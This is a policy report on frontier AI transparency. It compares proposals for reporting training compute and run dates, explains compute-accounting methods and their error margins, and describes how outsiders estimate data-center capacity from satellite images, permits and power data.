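Belfield writes that if all four figures line up, others can be confident that they are consistent and accurate. Agreement shows that the figures are consistent, but not that they are accurate, because all four come from the same company. A developer that wanted to hide the size of a run could invent four figures that fit together. The check becomes much stronger if one figure comes from another source, such as an estimate of the cluster's size based on satellite images and permits.

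### Calendar or release

Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, advises against tying new reporting requirements to model releases. Such a rule would be the easiest to write, because it could add questions to the system cards developers already publish at release. But companies are in a great hurry before a launch, and staff will do a poor job on any requirement that could delay it. Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use, which starts before release. A rule tied to releases also misses models that are never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

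Greenblatt would prefer companies to report every quarter, or within some period, such as a month, of each release. They would also have to report on an internal model that is well ahead of the public ones once staff have used it for a set time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for large developers rather than particular models. A quarterly duty fits that approach because a company can report even when it has released nothing new. McKernon and colleagues combine a release-based requirement with a regular schedule, proposing registration before public deployment and a review of each entry twice a year.

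Greenblatt acknowledges that if companies report on a fixed schedule, some models will come into use between reports, so results from an older model have to serve as evidence about a newer one. This is acceptable only if progress is fairly slow and safety measures have some slack, ideally enough for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons more than triple in six months, so the slack would have to be large.

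Reporting on a fixed schedule can be slower than requiring a report at release. If reports were due on the last day of each quarter, the September report would have arrived 27 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The June report would have disclosed Astra before its release only if it covered planned models or if OpenAI was already using Astra by then. Whether OpenAI was doing so is not public.

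Greenblatt's worry about rushed disclosures applies mostly to those that take work, such as a risk assessment. A company already knows when it plans to start a run and roughly how much compute it will use. A government could therefore ask for a short notice before each large run and another when staff start to use the model, and require risk assessments on a fixed schedule. Greenblatt opposes triggering requirements at internal deployment, partly because companies would resist publishing facts about unreleased models. That objection is weaker for a short notice that only the government sees.

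Hardware reports could give still earlier notice, because a company needs the chips before it can start the run. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that developers be required to report at least hardware stockpiles, capabilities and incidents. However, a stockpile does not show what the company will use it for.

### Public or confidential

Hadfield and colleagues chose confidential reports partly to protect trade secrets, and contrasted their registry with the public database in the EU's draft law at the time. Casper and colleagues proposed two versions of each document, a redacted one for the public and a full one for the authorities.

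Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report details of training only to governments. Test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers, provided those developers report too. The facts that are easiest to check would therefore reach the fewest people. Training details are restricted because they reveal a company's methods and costs, while test results are shared more widely because they need experts to interpret them. But restricting training details also means that fewer people could notice a false compute figure.

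Kolt and colleagues are more open about security than Belfield. They would share descriptions of access controls and personnel screening with experts and participating competitors, while Belfield would give the public a brief assurance and governments the details. Belfield's caution seems right for the details, because each additional recipient is another possible source of leaks. It makes less sense for the location of a large data center, since anyone can already see the building from above.

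Confidential reports can still leak. A single government database with the sites and defenses of every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies. Hadfield and colleagues say the registry must be highly secure, and McKernon and colleagues would limit it to the minimum information necessary. An agency can also ask to inspect sensitive security records at the company without taking copies.

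Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. If a company publishes the location and dates of a run, a power supplier or a former employee may notice a mistake. If the reports are confidential, the government has to do this checking. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal penalties for misreporting and independent auditors approved by regulators.

### Inputs and danger

Even a complete and honest report on compute would not measure danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct. But companies often learn what a model can do only after training or deployment, when someone may already have stolen it. Casper and colleagues add that until agencies can evaluate models well, cost and compute may be the only workable proxies. If a registration rule uses a poor proxy, some companies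 will have to file unnecessary paperwork.

These replies justify using compute to decide who must report, but not to decide which models are too dangerous to release. They also don't help with a small but dangerous model that never reaches the threshold. Belfield assumes that more compute will keep driving progress, and he says his proposals would be much less motivating without that assumption.

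The United States has long collected a fact of this kind. After the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* records that over 19,000 facilities filed the first reports, due in July 1988. Pounds do not measure harm, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others. EPA only later developed a model that weights releases by toxicity, and outside experts reviewed it in 1991, according to EPA's *Frequent Questions*.

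Reported releases fell by more than 45% from 1988 to 1994, but disclosure explains only part of the decline. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) found strong evidence that oil refineries became cleaner as a by-product of other pollution rules. Where disclosure did help, it was most likely because state and local governments used the data. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may be due to facilities that were below the threshold for reporting. *Information Disclosure Policy* (Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, 2009) found that when states published raw data, this lowered the pounds released but had little effect on health risks, while processing the data into more useful reports reduced those risks significantly.

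A government could similarly use FLOP counts to decide where to look, but companies might keep their training runs just below a threshold. AI also has no equivalent yet of the toxicity weights.

### Staff, burden and later restrictions

Someone in government has to process the reports. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, cannot assess models reliably on a budget of $15 million. On June 12, 2026, an export control order effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Third Way, the order was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not been involved in earlier evaluations.

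An agency needs less expertise to assess plain facts than test results. A few analysts can compare dates, chip counts and compute figures, but judging a test for biological weapons takes specialists. Whittlestone and Clark expect monitoring work to train people with these skills inside government, and Hadfield and colleagues expect the same of a registry. This is plausible only if somebody funds the posts. Without analysts, a registry would be in the same position as the states that published raw pollution data.

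Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warns that disclosure rules threaten to overwhelm startups and help their larger rivals. The firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in the outcome. Many of the disclosures Perault has in mind, such as safety testing procedures and predictions of speculative harms, take far more work to report than a start date does. Belfield replies that companies already have everything on his list, and a threshold at the scale of frontier training would exempt nearly all startups.

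Critics also fear that reporting will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers to act, and that a democracy should not shield itself from information. The fear has some basis, since Belfield himself describes how a requirement to give notice before a training run could grow into a mandatory risk assessment and, in time, a requirement for a regulator's approval. Lawmakers who want only the facts can pass a reporting law that gives the agency no power to stop a run, so granting that power would require a new law.

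## Measuring training compute and the timing of runs

Belfield and others want companies to report training compute and the dates of each run because developers know both in advance and can report them without testing the model. Developers estimate compute rather than counting every operation, and the figure depends on what they include. Dates are simpler to report, at least if a run has a clear beginning and end.

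### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model and uses the rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter (another word for a weight) for each token. Two go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weights. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. Training a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 4 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

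The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the run achieves. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations. Suppose the developer used 50,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of an H100, at 40% utilization for 60 days. The total is

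50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The two results agree within about 8%, which is very good for estimates of this kind. But a rule that applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold American rules have used, would cover the model only under the second method. The second figure would also fall below the threshold if utilization was 38%, and the first would rise above it, to 1.15 × 10²⁶, if post-training added 20%.

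Erben and colleagues recommend asking developers for both estimates and taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. Here that is 9.98 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. Averaging reduces the effect of an error in either method, but it can't establish whether a run this close to the threshold is above or below it.

Real estimates usually differ by more than 8%. In a comparison of 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both methods, the two figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Part of the gap comes from simplifications in the first formula. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. An official using the hardware method will be off by about a factor of two if they assume the wrong number format, because chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit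 ones.

The first method requires the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies guard closely. The second, the hardware method, needs records that are less sensitive and counts all the computation the chips performed, but it cannot distinguish between training techniques. It also misses work done on someone else's machines, such as when a developer buys outputs from another company's model. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts any method that the company believes is accurate within 30%. For an estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁵, that allows a true value from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶.

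### What to include

Both formulas require knowing which computation counts toward the model. This is hard in reinforcement learning because the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from only some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the model generates ten attempts for each one it learns from, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for every six used in learning. A developer who applies the first formula only to the tokens the model learned from would miss more than three quarters of the computation.

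Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles, largely to stop companies from making a model look cheaper than it was:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spent on the project, including failed runs.
2. Leave out free, open resources that others made.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
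4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly.

The sixth principle addresses how a developer could stay under a single threshold by changing the source of its data. A developer close to a compute limit could replace model-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute, with data written by people, which is expensive but takes none. A developer close to a cost limit could do the reverse. Measuring cost also helps when a company buys answers from another firm's model, since the invoice shows the price even if nobody outside that firm knows how much compute was used.

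Other counting rules differ from these on nearly every disputed item.

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs and discarded versions | Count | Leave out | Leave out if they only taught the staff something |
| Generating synthetic data | Count | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data is public |
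| Training the teacher model for distillation | Count, unless it is another developer's free, open model | Leave out, but count the compute for running the teacher | Leave out |
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count, including attempts the model generates to learn from | Count, but leave out the training of separate reward models |
| Merging existing models | Count, except for free, open models from others | Count a shared base once and add the extra training | Count the training behind all the weights used |
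| Safety work | Leave out if it has no effect on capability | Count if it changes the weights | Leave out tests and red-teaming |

Suppose the developer in the worked example spent 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and 1.9 × 10²⁵ on post-training. It also spent 1 × 10²⁵ generating private training data with a larger model of its own, 2 × 10²⁶ training that larger model, and 4 × 10²⁵ on a run it abandoned. From the same facts, Erben and colleagues' rules give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the Commission's give about 1.3 × 10²⁶, and Casper and colleagues' give 3.7 × 10²⁶, about three times as much as either of the others.

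The teacher model makes up most of that difference. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of under $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model V3 learned from. But if a company uses one teacher for ten later models, it is unclear whether each model's total should include all of the teacher's training compute or a tenth of it. Erben and colleagues leave the teacher's training out, partly because nobody can say how much it contributes to the new model's abilities.

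Failed runs and experiments can use as much compute as the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each used most of their R&D compute for other work. Some of that work will benefit several models, so assigning all of its compute to one would overstate that model's total.

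Exemptions create loopholes. A company could publish a half-finished model, call it an open resource, and continue training it without counting the compute already used. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released in roughly the six months before the project began. Their exemption for safety work has a similar weakness because training that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions for this reason.

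They suggest that developers need not track minor techniques in detail if these together use less than 20% of the total, arguing that thresholds are meant to separate models that differ by a factor of ten. In the worked example, however, post-training makes up 17% of the combined total, so a developer that left it out would report 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below the 10²⁶ threshold.

Itemized reports would help governments more than agreement on a single definition of training compute. If companies report separate figures for pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned runs, an official can add up the items that a given definition includes. An official who has only a total cannot recover the separate figures, and two companies' totals may not be comparable.

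### How well compute predicts capability

Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls regularly as training compute grows, but what the model can do is less closely related to compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined this relationship for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, with its training compute, release date and developer.

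Across all the models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores. It mattered much more for the best models, accounting for an estimated 77% of the top model's score in the first part of the period and 88% in the last part. The leading models had pulled ahead mainly by using more compute, about 5,000 times as much by the end of the period as at the start.

By one study's estimate, ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. But some models use compute much more efficiently than others. Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At the study's estimated rate of improvement, if the less efficient model scored 50%, the more efficient one would score about 78% with the same compute. For a mathematics benchmark, the gap in efficiency was 186-fold,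 perhaps because some developers had focused on mathematics. Compute may therefore be a poor guide to narrow skills such as hacking, which governments often care about most.

The study probably also overstates how well compute predicts the newest models. Its data ends in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and tokens, a formula that counts little of the compute used for reinforcement learning. Developers have since relied more on post-training. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, while DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of R1's compute on post-training and got large improvements in reasoning.

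Training totals also leave out the compute used to run a model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimate that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while AI computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that algorithms become two to six times as efficient each year, while the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a common scale and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to a fiftyfold fall. At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. At a twofold rate, it would still take 2.5 × 10²⁵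 after two years.

A yearly average may not describe this progress well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a series of improvements in small models and found a combined gain of about eightfold, far short of an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade. Much of the difference seems to come from scale. Today's language models are based on the transformer, which replaced an older design, the LSTM. That change helps large models much more than small ones, and at 2023 training budgets it accounts for a 352-fold gain by itself. If most progress comes from a few such changes, regulators can't expect a compute threshold to become outdated at a steady rate.

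### The debate on compute thresholds

These findings bear on a 2024 debate about compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued that a fixed threshold would soon pick out the wrong models, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and smaller models often outperformed larger ones. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter, arguing that compute correlates with capability and risk, and that regulators can measure it early and have outsiders verify it. They did not propose using compute to decide how dangerous a model is or which safeguards it needs.

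Evidence since then has supported parts of both positions. The wide differences in efficiency and the growth of post-training both support Hooker's warning about smaller models. But the most capable models have continued to need enormous amounts of compute, and a run's planned FLOP total is still available before there is a model to test. A compute threshold can therefore identify most companies at the frontier, but it will miss some capable models below it.

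Recent work mostly gives compute thresholds a limited role. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls them a useful "pre-screen" during training, but not a system for governing a model afterwards. Every threshold it surveys is based on training compute rather than the compute used to run a model.

Researchers still disagree on where to set the compute threshold. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators could concentrate on a small group, and reviewing it twice a year. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

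Whether regulators should raise or lower the compute threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the largest models, they must raise it as training runs grow. Continuing to cover the same abilities requires lowering it as methods improve, which would bring in many more developers.

Proposals for international treaties differ even more, because some would use compute thresholds to ban training, not just to require reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals. Four set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One has a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, to prevent developers from stopping just below the main limit and then improving the model at length. A 40% error in measuring compute matters far more if crossing the threshold makes a training run illegal than if it only triggers a short report.

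### Outside estimates

Most reported totals come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to check them. Comparing the two formulas can expose a careless error, but neither this comparison nor Belfield's cross-check can expose invented figures that are consistent with each other.

The main outside source is Epoch AI, whose database tracks the training compute, size and hardware of more than 3,200 AI systems. Its estimates are fairly good when a developer publishes the inputs. The average gap of 1.4 between the two methods comes from models with published inputs, and earlier work found that the methods differ by at most a factor of two even when researchers have to guess some inputs.

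Training compute is harder to measure for the newest models. Erben and colleagues say it is unusual for developers to report it. Of the companies with reasoning models at the time, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. In a current example, OpenAI has said only that the training run for GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs.

Suppose that run used exactly 100,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. Erben and colleagues say that recent large runs usually last two to four months. Running the chips for 60 days at 20% utilization would give a total of about 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 120 days at 60% would give 6.2 × 10²⁶. Newer chips are faster, so the true figure could be several times higher. An outsider could conclude that Astra probably passed 10²⁶ but could not say by how much. That would be enough reason to ask OpenAI for a report, but the estimate would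 be too imprecise to check the number in it.

Some outside estimates cover a whole company instead of one run. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from the total data center power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use. Such figures set an upper limit on the compute a company could have used for a single model.

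Erben and colleagues suggest also checking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would catch only gross underreporting, because efficiency can differ 41-fold between models from the same developer, and a strong score may just reflect good engineering. The check depends on a benchmark too, so it has the same problems as model tests.

### When a run starts and ends

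How early officials can learn a training run's dates depends on how far ahead the developer settles its plans. Erben and colleagues describe what a developer is likely to know at each stage.

| Stage | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | The most compute it could use, and a rough model size |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | An approximate number of parameters and amount of data |
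| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and a better compute estimate |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | The final setup and a confident estimate |
| Start of training | Day 0 | How the chips are actually performing |
| End of training | Usually 2–6 months later | The final total |

The study's figures are rough because it had little public information to draw on and relied partly on informal conversations with company employees. It also isn't fully consistent. Its summary recommends notice three to four weeks before training, when companies settle how much compute to allocate, but its timetable has companies committing chips no more than two weeks before.

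The EU's rule is less exact about the date. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, and under the guidelines it should estimate the compute before the main run begins. If the developer in the worked example committed its chips two weeks before training, its report would be due on the day training started, but if it committed them only three days before, the report could arrive as late as day 11 of the 60-day pre-training run. In that case officials would get no advance notice of the run, though they would still have seven weeks before pre-training ended.

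Under the guidelines, a company should report its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how it reached that estimate. The guidelines don't list start and end dates among the items to report. A company that estimates compute from its hardware would probably reveal the planned duration of the run anyway, but one that uses parameters and tokens could leave it out.

Chip counts can show that a claimed duration is impossible, as in Belfield's cross-check, but the check is imprecise because utilization is uncertain. With 50,000 chips, the run in the worked example takes 120 days at 20% utilization and 40 days at 60%. Delivery records can also rule out a start date before the chips arrived.

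Electricity use provides another check. Epoch AI's figures for the Abilene campus work out to about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, 50,000 chips draw about 40 megawatts and use some 58 gigawatt-hours in 60 days. If the site used only half as much, the reported run could hardly have taken place there as described. Even if it used the full amount, the chips could have been serving customers for part of that time. An official would need job logs or records from the cloud provider to find out. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing, but when a developer owns its data centers, no outside company keeps such records.

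The chips may not train on every day between a run's start and end dates. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026. If the 60 days in the worked example included a two-week pause, the run would have used 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.04 × 10²⁶, so a useful report would list pauses. Hardware failures matter much less. During the training of Llama 3, a GPU failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilization by only an estimated 1%.

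### Runs without a clear end

Training compute and the timing of runs are easiest to measure when a company trains a model once and moves on, but developers increasingly return to an existing model to train it on new data or with more reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues expect that some may move to continuous training, in which compute builds up gradually and no single decision marks the start of a new model.

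The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run. Any later training by the same company counts as part of the same model and adds to its total compute. This stops a company from resetting the count with each update, but it makes the start date less informative, because a model could gain important new abilities two years after the only start date on record.

A different rule applies when another company does the extra training. That company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 3.2 × 10²⁵. Post-training on the scale of the worked example, 1.9 × 10²⁵, would be well below that. Yet post-training took a similar share of R1's compute and greatly improved its reasoning.

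Erben and colleagues suggest that a company that trains continuously should give notice when it commits to a plan that will pass the threshold within a set period. Governments could also ask for the dates of each large block of training, such as any above 10²⁵ FLOP, whether or not the company calls the result a new model. The post-training in the worked example would then have its own start date, and officials would know when to test the model again.

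### What governments can do with these facts

A company can tell a government its planned compute total and start date days or weeks before training begins, and months before there is a finished model to test. It could give notice earlier, but three months before training it may not have settled the model's size.

A developer can use its own records to check a training run's compute and timing, and so can an auditor or agency with access to those records. Outsiders without that access can often tell that a run was very large, but they can seldom confirm its total compute or the day it began.

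A start date taken from job logs should be right to within a day or so, but an expected end date can slip by weeks, or become meaningless if the company pauses the run. Compute estimates from different methods normally differ by a factor of 1.4, and different accounting rules can add a factor of three. Officials should therefore ask for the items that make up the total and treat a model just below a threshold much like one just above it.

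With that much uncertainty, compute can help decide which companies must report, and the dates of training runs can help agencies schedule tests, but neither shows whether a finished model is safe to release.

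## Observing data centers from outside

Even if a developer keeps the size of a training run secret, it can't hide a building that holds tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can follow the building from bare ground to full operation and estimate its computing capacity. Epoch AI does this for 99 sites, mostly using sources that anyone can read or buy.

### Finding a site

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outside the building, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators stand in a row alongside. The third feature is a nearby substation, which in American images looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on it.

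A search for a data center usually starts with a hint. After the New York Times reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI looked through free satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. It recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A search for one of Meta's sites also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Permits provide details that images don't show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the applications online. These include the number and size of the generators, and often the owner, the address, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Generator capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power.

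Requests for a grid connection can come before any construction, but some are speculative, so a request alone is weak evidence that anyone will build.

It is harder to tell when a finished building starts running. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. Images sometimes give better clues, such as rows of parked cars where construction trucks used to be. In an August 2026 image of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, colored streaks over some of the cooling fans suggested that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* cites this as evidence that the building was operational.

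### From fans to FLOP

To estimate a data center's capacity, Epoch AI starts with the cooling equipment, because a site needs enough of it to remove the heat from its computers. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model puts the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, and a calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gives about 212. Dividing cooling capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat gives the IT power, the power the computing equipment can draw.

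The number of chips a building can hold can be estimated from its power capacity. One building at OpenAI's Abilene campus has 103 megawatts of IT power. Its Nvidia chips draw about 1.2 kilowatts each, and the rest of the servers and network raise this by a factor of 1.74, to 2.1 kilowatts per chip. The building can therefore hold about 49,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, which most frontier training runs use, so the building's peak is about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

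The last step is from speed to a total. A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, less than half of that building, running at 40% utilization, would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ / (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days.

| Step | Assumption | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling to IT power | The type, number and size of units show their capacity | Usually within a factor of 1.4; a factor of 2 is possible |
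| IT power to chips | The owner installed chips it had bought about three months earlier | Compute per megawatt is 2.6 times as high at Abilene as at Horinger |
| Chips to FLOP/s | The run uses 8-bit numbers | A factor of 2 if it uses 16-bit numbers |
| FLOP/s to total FLOP | 40% utilization, with the whole cluster on one run | 19 days at 60% and 58 days at 20%; no limit if the cluster also does other work |

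The 1.4 in the first row covers about 80% of estimates. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's results were 77% to 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI treated the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, it got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

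Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the first step doesn't work for them. For these sites, Epoch AI relies more on permits, chip data and company statements.

### Coverage

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total from chip sales. Coverage has improved quickly from 2025, when an earlier dataset, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, captured only 10–20% of capacity.

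The 99 sites have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is second with 1,037 megawatts, and Abilene is third with 824. But Abilene has about a quarter more computing capacity than New Carlisle because its chips do more computation per megawatt, so ranking sites by power alone would give the wrong order for computing capacity.

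China is badly underrepresented in the database. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites then in it were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. Trackers also disagree about well-known American sites. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

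Small sites are the bigger problem for anyone looking for training runs. Epoch AI says many data centers below 100 megawatts may be missing and could together hold a significant amount of compute. The cluster in the 29-day example would need only about 42 megawatts of IT power with Abilene's chips, or 106 with Horinger's. A company could therefore pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a month at a site that no public tracker lists.

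### Abilene, from cleared land to eight buildings

The history of the Abilene campus shows how early outsiders can learn about a site. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI. The date for the first building shell comes from the project tracker Cleanview, and the date for the gas plant application comes from Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on large computing sites.

| Date | Event | Evidence | IT power running |
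|---|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing begins | Satellite images | 0 |
| December 2024 | First building shell complete | Project tracking | 0 |
| January 2025 | Application for a 360.5-megawatt gas plant | Permit application | 0 |
| June 28, 2025 | Building 1 nearly finished, with chillers in place; first racks of chips arriving | Satellite image, OpenAI statement | 0 |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 running | Satellite image, builder's announcement | 103 MW |
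| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 running | State construction filing, satellite images | 206 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 running | Satellite image, Oracle post | 412 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 running | Oracle earnings call | 618 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 running | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings | 824 MW |

The first land clearing at Abilene gave an observer almost 16 months' notice of the first running building, and the gas plant application gave about eight. The campus had been visible from above for 23 months when OpenAI named it as the training site of GPT-5.5 on April 29, 2026. The images could not have shown which model OpenAI was training there or when the run began.

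The final row has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image is from July, and Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, so a quarter of the site's estimated current capacity is extrapolated.

The New Carlisle data center took a little over 16 months to go from land clearing to its first running buildings. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction to September 2024, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 9, 2024, seven months earlier. For the site's next phase, Epoch AI used a May 2026 air permit to project the power capacity of buildings it expects to be running 22 months later, in March 2028.

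Such forecasts can slip. In Epoch AI's data on record-setting sites, New Carlisle was due to reach about 820,000 H100-equivalents on June 21, 2026, but the site's own record now lists October 19. The planned user of a site can also change. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the user of that expansion.

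### Official surveys and grid registers

Governments could replace many of these estimates with measurements, but so far they have mostly been interested in electricity, and even that data is limited. In their *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory use a model of equipment shipments to project that data centers could use 11.8% of American electricity by 2030. Their scenarios range from 9.5% to 15.3%.

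The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has begun surveying data center operators. In March 2026, it launched three voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one data center. In April, it announced plans for a mandatory survey, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

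EIA published its proposal for a national data center energy survey on November 27. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would cover every data center designed for at least one megawatt of IT power and would go to about 1,400 respondents once a year. Each response would take about nine hours to complete. The notice doesn't specify whether answering would be mandatory. EIA is accepting comments until January 26, 2027.

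This survey would be of limited use for early warning. Its threshold is low enough to include the 42-megawatt cluster, but the 2027 survey would collect data for 2026. EIA would also publish only aggregates under a confidentiality law, so an official who wanted to know about one company's site would need another source. The notice does not list the questions, so it is unclear whether EIA will ask what the machines do.

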